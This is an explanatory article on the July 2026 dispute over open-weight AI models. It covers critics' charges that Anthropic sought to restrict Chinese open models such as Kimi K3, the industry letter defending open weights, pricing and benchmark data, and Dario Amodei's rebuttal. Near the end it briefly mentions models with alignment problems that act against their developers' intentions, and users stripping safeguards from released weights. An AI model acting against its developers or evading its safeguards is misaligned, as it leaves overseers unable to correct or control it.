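# Accusations that Anthropic sought to restrict open-weight AI, and Dario Amodei's July 2026 rebuttal

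## Open-weight models and the dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the American AI industry argued publicly over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The strongest new ones came from China. Officials in Washington were considering restrictions on them, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the American AI company Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business from this competition. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said Anthropic does want tighter controls on chips going to China, action against the large-scale training of rival models on American models' outputs, and compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, open or not. Much of the argument is about what a developer gives up by releasing a model.

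### What releasing the weights changes

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is good, and anyone with the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the July events, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so running it requires owning or renting a rack of expensive servers.

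With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own or its partners' servers, and customers send in requests and get answers back. The developer can watch the traffic, refuse some requests, close an account or switch the whole model off. Anthropic had to switch off its Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026 because of US export controls (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

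Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model privately, train it further on their own data, or strip out its safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it can take down only its own copy. Both sides of the July dispute accept this but disagree about what follows from it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter defending open weights, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei makes the same point in his post on Anthropic's website and adds that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to such models.

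Many businesses that use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of downloading them. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes American startups that do this with Chinese models so that their users' data stays in the United States. Because these businesses rely on hosts, the US government could make a Chinese model much harder to use in America by pressuring the hosts, even though it could not remove copies from circulation.

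Journalists and companies often loosely call these models "open-source". Open-source software comes with the source code that programmers need to understand and rebuild it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that an open-weight release usually lacks the full training code and data, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. The licence may also impose conditions. For an earlier model, Kimi K2, the developer added a clause to the permissive MIT licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Kimi K3 also has a modified MIT licence, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

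### Anthropic's position in the market

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It earns its money by selling access to its Claude models. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI, and by July it was preparing to sell shares to the public. All of its models are closed. At the end of July the company had "so far refused to release any open weight models" (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*), and there is no sign that it released any between then and early December 2026.

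Anthropic sells only closed models, which sets it slightly apart from its two closest rivals. OpenAI and Google also earn most of their revenue from closed models, but *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) points out that OpenAI offers some open ones. Axios judges that Anthropic has also pushed harder for regulation than any other laboratory. Its closed models and long record of asking for rules were bound to attract suspicion once the rules under discussion might apply to cheaper open competitors.

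### Why Chinese open-weight models matter commercially

The main attraction is price. Leading American developers recover the enormous cost of training by charging for every use of a closed model. Many Chinese developers release their weights instead, partly because this gets programmers around the world to test and improve the models, according to the technology analyst Alvin Graylin in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Any hosting company can then offer the model, and the hosts compete with each other. A data specialist at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to competing models, said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones, according to Quartz (2026). For routine work, the best model is often more than a customer needs. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using one for everyday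 jobs to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

How far American companies have switched to Chinese models is harder to measure. OpenRouter has the most direct data. American companies there sent more than 30% of their tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage) to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July 2026, with a peak of 46%. By mid-July the share had reached 58%, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so one would expect them to switch first.

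Spending records from the payments company Ramp show a much smaller share for open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that bought any AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated business purchases. Ramp's measure counts businesses rather than volume and would miss a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but it is probably the better guide to American business as a whole. The OpenRouter share reflects developers who can change supplier with a line of code, which is still a worry for a company about to sell its shares.

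### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, made Kimi K3 available on Thursday 16 July 2026. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's own service. The company published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised.

On 17 July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of nine evaluations. This put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The prices and the rivals' scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

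| Model | Type | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | closed | 10.00 | 50.00 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | closed | 5.00 | 30.00 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | open-weight | 3.00 | 15.00 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | open-weight | 0.95 | 4.00 | 44 |

Early coverage said Kimi K3 matched American models "at a fraction of the cost", which is fair against Fable 5's list prices but misleading against OpenAI's model. Artificial Analysis calculated that an average task in its index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 came so close to GPT-5.6 Sol presumably because it uses more tokens per answer. Older, weaker Chinese models were much cheaper. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at $0.32 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. Kimi K3 was new in being an open-weight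 model within three points of the index's leader, when the next best open-weight model was nine points below the leader.

Kimi K3's ranking also depended on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on the day of release that developers in blind comparisons preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. Governments worry more about a model's ability to attack computer systems, and official American and British tests of that ability put Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, based its rough estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. Britain's AI Security Institute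 had earlier estimated that open models in general were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### The events from 16 to 27 July

Washington reacted within days. On Monday 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025, but officials wary of regulation had blocked each attempt. According to the report, Kimi K3 had revived the idea, with options ranging from trade blacklisting to official warnings. The report also quoted a post Sacks had written the day before, accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

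The same week, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot had allegedly copied an Anthropic model, which made Anthropic both the apparent victim of the Chinese developer and a suspected beneficiary of any measure against it. By Friday, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was trying to separate the two issues by backing open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft.

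That Friday, 24 July, a group of technology companies published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on the social network X. None of the three leading closed-model developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed at first, but two of them did over the weekend. OpenAI's name was on the letter by Sunday 26 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* confirms that Google signed too. Anthropic was then the only one of the three that had not signed, and its absence drew news coverage of its own.

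Amodei's answer, "Our position on open-weights models" (the July post), appeared on Monday 27 July, the same day as Kimi K3's weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) covered it on Monday as that day's news, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote on Tuesday that it had come out late the night before. Some outlets give the wrong date, including The Next Web, whose *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) puts it on Sunday.

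On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for government help in building tools to slow AI development deliberately if that became necessary. It is easy to confuse with the earlier July letter, but it is not about open weights. Amodei did sign the petition, as Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development*.

### The July letter

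The letter is about two pages long and is addressed to American policymakers, but it does not contain the words "China" or "Moonshot". It begins with the history of open-source software, which started as a challenge to tightly held code and now runs most of the internet. The signatories argue that open weights could similarly widen access to AI, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also say that openness makes AI safer, because more people can find and fix faults.

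The signatories' requests are fairly modest. They want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Because developers routinely use distillation, they ask the government not to treat the technique in general as theft, and to deal with unlawful cases through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, and the signatories praise rigorous evaluation, so a company could sign and still favour some kind of safety testing. A refusal to sign is likewise weak evidence that a company wants a ban. The letter opposes prohibition but also makes a contested claim about security, which is the part Amodei rejected.

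Accounts of who organised the letter differ a little. Shepard, reporting on launch day, described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the text, while Masnick says Nvidia put it together. Both companies host a copy, so joint leadership seems the safest description. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises later New York Times reporting that traced the effort further back. According to that summary, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House, and worked out a counter-argument in private messages and calls. If that is right, Google had helped to prepare the case before it signed the letter. The administration dropped the idea of restrictions after the outcry, at least for the time being.

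Reports give very different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. Nvidia's original document of 24 July has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* gives 77 as the total at launch. That cannot be right, since the 77 include Google and OpenAI, which signed only over the weekend. It must be the count on about 27 or 28 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August. A day later, the copy of the letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories. Amazon and SpaceX had joined by then, but Anthropic still had not.

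## What the critics accused Anthropic of

Amodei denied that Anthropic had sought a ban on open-weight models, but only some of his critics' accusations depended on whether it had. Some critics thought it had asked for one. Others thought it was pressing officials in private, or that the rules it openly supports would drive out open-weight models without formally banning them. Nearly all of them suspected that it was protecting its own sales. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false. A company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and back rules that happen to ruin its cheaper competitors, and its warnings could be right even if it cared only about profit.

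| Charge | What Anthropic is supposed to have done | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban charge | Asked for a prohibition of open-weight models | Its published statements, and the bills it endorsed |
| Lobbying charge | Privately pressed officials to restrict open-weight models, above all Chinese ones | Lobbying records and accounts of meetings |
| Effect charge | Supported measures that would work as a ban, whatever their name | The content of the rules and their likely cost to developers of open models |
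| Motive charge | Used safety arguments to protect its business from cheaper rivals | Cases where its commercial interest and its stated fears point in different directions |

### The ban charge

The bluntest accusation came from David Sacks, an AI investor who had been the Trump administration's "AI czar" in 2025. By July 2026 he had given up that title but was still influential, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He was an outside adviser, so his posts on X were not statements of government policy.

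On Friday 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks told Axios he was wary of "bureaucratic controls" and blamed them partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means a company shapes rules to serve itself, for example by raising its rivals' costs. Two days later, in his post about the leading closed laboratories and their "open-source competition", he also called the laboratories "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models and said they had "laid their cards on the table", Axios reported.

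The duopoly can only be OpenAI and Anthropic, so Sacks was accusing both in his post of 19 July. After OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, he singled out Anthropic, writing that the entire tech industry "save for Anthropic" had come out in favour of open source AI. He added, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source," and urged the rest of the industry to "watch these guys like a hawk". The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* collected these posts and those of other critics.

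The posts contain little evidence for the ban charge. Sacks says the companies want a ban, but in the passages that reporters quoted he names no bill, filing or speech in which either of them asked for one. He seems to have expected this objection. According to the summary in The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI* (2026), he predicted that the other side would soon insist that nobody wanted to ban open source, only to limit who could use it, who could contribute to it, how powerful it could become and whether users could remove the guardrails. Sacks thought these limits would have the same effect as a ban. This changes the charge from wanting a ban to wanting limits that amount to one. Anthropic also has little to gain from denying that it wants a ban, because Sacks had already described such a denial as part of the campaign.

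### The lobbying charge

The lobbying accusation circulated in July mostly as an assumption. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast and newsletter, wrote that "most assume" Anthropic is lobbying for a ban behind closed doors, but offered no source. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" regularly brought the idea of a ban to the administration, but did not name Anthropic.

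The companies' general message to officials was better known. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Such a warning may well lead officials to conclude that the government should restrict the models, and a company can foresee that. But officials could address the risks in several ways, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios in the same report that China's progress with open weights was "not an argument against openness".

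### The effect charge

Xe Iaso, a software developer and blogger, made the plainest case that Anthropic's proposals would in effect ban open-weight AI. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) argues that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban", and that a company asking for something that amounts to a ban is asking for a ban. Iaso drafted the post in late July and published it on 24 September, with a note that circumstances had since changed.

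Iaso says developers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines, set their own rules about acceptable use, and feed them private data that no outside company will see. Iaso expects that progress would stay inside large companies' laboratories if officials had to review models before release. Iaso also complains, with some justice, that Amodei's post says little about what the testing would involve.

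The post's example is a poor fit, though, because Iaso runs a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for dull jobs such as summarising chat messages, and Amodei spoke approvingly of proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. A model like Kimi K3 is a harder case for Amodei.

Iaso does not claim to know why Anthropic wants testing, and says one possible reason is a sincere wish to make the world better. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, is less generous, and sums up Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible".

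Masnick's full argument is more nuanced than this line. He accepts that export controls on chips don't target a business model, and that the testing Amodei wants would also cover Claude, though he fears that only the largest companies could afford the paperwork. He mainly objects to the proposed crackdown on distillation. He argues that tests would catch a dangerous ability however a model acquired it, so the crackdown adds nothing to safety and must be meant to hold back cheaper competitors. Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown is that distillation helps China get around the limits on chips, which testing would not prevent. If Masnick were right that the crackdown has no safety purpose, that would be much better evidence about Anthropic's motives than the fact that it sells closed models.

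Other advocates of open models told Axios that if the government treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, it could end up restricting models whose developers never copied anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed models. His concern applies regardless of who pushed for the restriction.

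### The motive charge

Investors tended to focus on Anthropic's motive. Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, found the list of companies that had not signed the July letter "far more interesting" than the list of those that had, and tagged Claude in the post. The Next Web quotes both. Some commentators put the accusation in their headlines, as in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, whose subtitle claims that Amodei's doomsday fears "conveniently" crush his competition.

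The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that Anthropic's models are often the best at coding, but that the lead is modest and probably temporary because competitors learn from the leader's outputs. In its view, the lead could become large and lasting if the government stopped them from doing so. Anthropic would keep unrestricted use of its own models while everyone else worked within its guardrails, which the magazine calls "a familiar monopoly strategy". The magazine acknowledges that Amodei has denied advocating a ban, so its case rests on the charges about effect and motive. It also suspects that Anthropic hopes its reputation for guardrails could win favour with a future Democratic administration.

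These critics differ on how dishonest they think Anthropic is. If the safety case is a pretext, the company's leaders either do not believe it or would not press it if it cost them money. Gurley's remark is compatible with a milder charge, that they believe what they say but find it easier to believe because it suits them. Jeremy Howard, a researcher and advocate of open models, made a similar point about Anthropic's staff after one employee answered posts by the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft with jokes about looking forward to the release of those companies' own source code. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, Howard was amazed at how many capable people stop thinking clearly when an issue affects their employer. Such self-serving belief is common, and an outsider can hardly tell it apart from honest conviction. The milder charge is the more plausible of the two, and it does less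 damage to Amodei's claim that protection from competition was never his goal.

### The same accusation in 2025

The accusations predate Kimi K3. On 30 July 2025, Amodei rejected one of them on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. The claim, which people had attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others, was that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He also called the argument about open source a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read a large language model the way a programmer reads source code.

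Nvidia's spokesperson answered that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe and less democratic (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Anthropic responded on a different subject, standing by its recent public submission in favour of export controls, which restrict Nvidia's sales of chips to China. Besides defending open models, Nvidia also had a more direct commercial quarrel with Anthropic over these controls.

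In October 2025 the dispute was about regulation in general. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* recounts that it began after Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Sacks, then still the administration's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" and complained that it promoted regulation that would stifle innovation and startups. Anthropic had been the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, California's law on transparency for leading AI developers, and had repeatedly opposed a federal bill to impose a ten-year block on state regulation of AI.

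Anthropic's most prominent defender was Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, who called the company "one of the good guys" and said that Greylock had invested in it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports both Hoffman's defense and Sacks's denial that he was targeting the company. As evidence, Sacks pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

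Amodei replied on 21 October with a statement in which he complained of a "recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He spent much of it stressing common ground with the administration. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses and minimise harmful ones, and according to 404 Media he affirmed Anthropic's commitment to American leadership and its support for startups. He also promised, in the text on Anthropic's website, that the company would "stand up for the policies we believe are right". This rebutted the idea that Anthropic was hostile to the government or to startups. But a company engaged in regulatory capture would profess the same goals, so the statement could do little to answer the accusation about Anthropic's motives.

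The following month Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing champion of open models, again tied the accusation to open source. Anthropic had just reported that hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm, LeCun told him on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun wrote that they were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". The incident was an awkward argument for restricting open models, since the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model.

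### Whether the motive charge holds

Critics who question Anthropic's motives usually argue that the company earns its money from closed models, that restrictions on cheap open-weight models would protect that income, and that its safety case is therefore a pretext.

Both premises are broadly sound. Axios wrote that closed-model laboratories "stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models". Amodei acknowledges in his post on Anthropic's website that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. If Moonshot did distil one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic also has its own commercial grievance.

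Anthropic's commercial interest does not show that its safety warnings are wrong. A smoke alarm maker profits when people fear fire, but that does not show how often houses burn down. The interest is a reason to examine the safety case more closely rather than ignore it. Officials should not take Anthropic's word for how dangerous a competitor's model is, and should prefer tests by people with no commercial stake in the result.

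The same suspicion applies to the companies that backed open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) grouped the first signatories of the July letter by business: chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. The model developers among them, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights. By the site's account, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, so hardly any of them had much to lose from the policy they were defending.

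Nvidia has a particularly large interest in open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers, but they want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Forlini notes that companies running open-weight models could in time replace them as Nvidia's main customers. Tom's Hardware adds that these companies, unlike Google and Amazon, have no in-house chips to use instead. Huang said early in 2026 that open models already generated a quarter of all tokens.

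Smaller signatories gain too. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, would pay less for those models, and its president, Michele Catasta, openly welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models. Forlini did not believe either camp acted mainly on principle. According to The AI Daily Brief, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, similarly did not consider Nvidia a credible voice in the argument. If commercial interest were enough to refute a position, it would refute both the July letter and Anthropic's case.

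Commercial interest is a poor guide to which companies signed the letter. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, yet both signed. So did Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as Anthropic's largest investor. Something other than the closed business model must therefore explain why Anthropic did not sign. One can object that OpenAI and Google signed only after a weekend of public pressure, that both offer some open models, and that signing was easy. But that ease also counts in Anthropic's favour. The technology writer Packy McCormick said the company could easily have signed the letter and lobbied quietly against it, and that he respected that it had not.

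Cases in which safety and profit conflict would be more telling evidence of Anthropic's motives. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block releases of frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. That would restrict Anthropic's own best models, which a purely self-interested company might be expected to avoid. But someone who suspects regulatory capture could reply that an incumbent will accept a burden it can bear if the same burden drives its rivals out of business. The proposal therefore weakens the accusation about motives only to the extent that it spares smaller competitors.

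On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off everywhere. It called the order disproportionate and argued that the capability was widely available from other models. The Next Web noted that this argument closely resembles the July letter's case for open weights, which is that restricting one kind of model takes it away from people who obey the rules but leaves the capability in the world. To a sceptic, it looks as if Anthropic favoured restrictions until one affected its own models.

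The Next Web also supplied a reply to this charge, which is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw, while a developer that publishes weights can do neither. The site called this coherent and also "extremely convenient", and both descriptions seem right. It wrote this before Anthropic had commented on the letter. In his later post, Amodei opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, arguing that bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is the same objection to restrictions that fall on the law-abiding, applied to his competitors' products, and it is some evidence that he doesn't reserve the argument for Anthropic.

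The charge that Anthropic's warnings were self-interested may owe its wide appeal more to people's views on risk than to anything Anthropic did. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued that most people who discuss open weights do not share the laboratories' expectations of how powerful and dangerous AI will become. People who think the dangers are imaginary need another explanation for the warnings, and profit is the obvious one. If Mollick is right, evidence about the dangers would do more to settle the charge than further argument about Anthropic's sincerity.

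### The exchange of August 2026

The criticism continued after Amodei's post. In mid-August the technology investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said something like Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

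Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said anything of the kind, and its chief brand and communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee on X for "setting the record straight", but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging.

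The quotation deserves very little weight, because Baker heard it secondhand from people he did not name. It is consistent with what Amodei says in public, which explains why listeners believed it but does not show that he said it. Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not personally addressed the claim. That is true, but it proves little because Anthropic had flatly denied it. Even if Amodei did say it, he would have been making a forecast about the economy, not asking for anyone's models to be restricted.

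Amodei, who rarely uses social media, replied to Baker at length on X on Saturday 15 August. He said it was a "false choice" to either hand AI to a few companies and politicians through regulation or distribute it widely. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation as shorthand for regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He thinks which view is right depends on what a rule contains. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, and offered a rough analogy to courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does.

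Amodei then responded to the charge about motive, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers, and the testing process Anthropic had urged the administration to adopt, which would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them. He also cited "Pacing the Frontier", the petition of 28 July. In Anthropic's preferred version, any slowdown would apply to the very best models and not to those catching up, which he wrote "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers, including open-weights".

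This is a better answer than a statement of good intentions, because outsiders can check it against the text of the rules. It answers the October 2025 complaint about startups fairly well, but it is a weaker answer in the July 2026 dispute. The open-weight model at issue then was Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier, and Amodei wrote in the same post that he is "very supportive" of testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. The competitor most likely to take Anthropic's customers is therefore also the most likely to face the tests. His point about pacing is stronger, since a rule that slowed only the leaders would take away Anthropic's main commercial advantage, but in August it was still a preference about a scheme that did not exist.

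Amodei also denied that open weights are enough to prevent a concentration of power. He argued that AI inherently concentrates power because better models need more computing power, and that open weights mostly shift the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. Later in the post, he responded to Baker's complaint that his warnings had set the public against AI. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he blamed a long-standing "crisis of trust" in companies and governments and said he would keep speaking honestly about the risks.

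Sacks replied mostly by warning of the consequences of creating a regulator. He wrote that it would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He added that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, whereas his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

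Kahn agreed with Amodei that the choice was a false one. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, and that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than America's. He conceded that large chains cope with regulation more easily than small businesses because they can spread the cost and have political connections. Even an honest regulator with sensible rules would favour big companies to that extent, whatever Anthropic's reasons for wanting a regulator.

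## What Amodei's post of 27 July says

Amodei's post of 27 July, on Anthropic's website, has a narrower subject than regulation in general, which he was arguing about by August. It is a little over a thousand words long, plus five footnotes, and he denies the accusations in only a few sentences. In the rest he explains which dangers worry him, why banning Chinese models would not reduce them, and what he wants the government to do instead.

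### The denial

Amodei opens with the reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He mentions the July letter and the accusation that Anthropic wants a ban to protect its business. He then writes in bold type, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," which is the sentence most news reports quoted. The reprint in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) keeps the bold type.

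"Never" covers Anthropic's whole history, so the accuracy of the claim depends on what the company had said before. "Advocated" would normally include private conversations as well as public statements. The claim is only about Anthropic, so it doesn't cover investors, allied groups or other laboratories. "A ban on open-weights models" is less clear, because it could mean a ban on all such models or any ban that covers some of them. Amodei has just been discussing Chinese models, so most readers would take him to be denying that Anthropic wanted a ban on those too.

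In his closing summary, Amodei says that he and Anthropic have not been, and are not, "advocating for a ban on open-weights models as a category". This version adds Amodei himself and the present day, but it denies only advocating a ban on all open-weight models. Midway through the post, he similarly says that a "blanket ban" is "neither the correct remedy nor something we have called for".

Amodei probably needed the qualifier to make his denial accurate, though a suspicious reader could see a retreat from a sweeping denial to a lawyerly one. He wants compulsory safety tests before release, and a test that no model could fail would be pointless, so his own policy might keep some open-weight models from being published. The closing version therefore describes his position better than the bold sentence does. It is also a weaker denial, and Anthropic could support several of the restrictions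 its critics feared without contradicting it.

| Possible restriction | Would supporting it contradict the closing denial? | Amodei's view elsewhere in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open-weight models | Yes | Opposes it |
| Ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models | No | Opposes it as no help against the dangers he fears most |
| Bar on releasing models, open or closed, that fail safety tests | No | Wants compulsory tests but does not say what should follow a failure |
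| Penalties for models built by large-scale distillation | No | Wants "policy interventions" but names none |
| Conditions on American companies that host Chinese models | No | Does not discuss them |

According to PPC Land's summary of Axios' reporting, the White House had considered conditions of this last kind in an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Many hosts might drop the models rather than accept that liability. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations with which trade requires a licence. Neither idea was a ban on open-weight models as a category.

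Amodei also qualifies his praise for open models, calling them "a public good" if they "don't have dangerous capabilities". In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called this statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, thought Amodei had left readers "to draw the obvious conclusion" about such models. That is slightly unfair, since Amodei does say that they should have to be tested for safety before release. But he never says whether anyone could still publish the weights of a model that tests had shown to be dangerous.

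### Why he thinks banning Chinese models would not help

Amodei bases his case against a ban on two fears, both of which he described in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. To show that the US government shares this concern, he cites a speech by Vice President Vance and the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment.

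This danger does not depend on anyone publishing a model. Amodei thinks the worst case may be a model trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. Stopping an American startup from using a published Chinese model would not reduce that danger.

His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Here he does think openness matters, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and in a footnote he quotes Britain's AI Security Institute making the same point. But he argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not reach most of the people he worries about, because they are not lawful American businesses.

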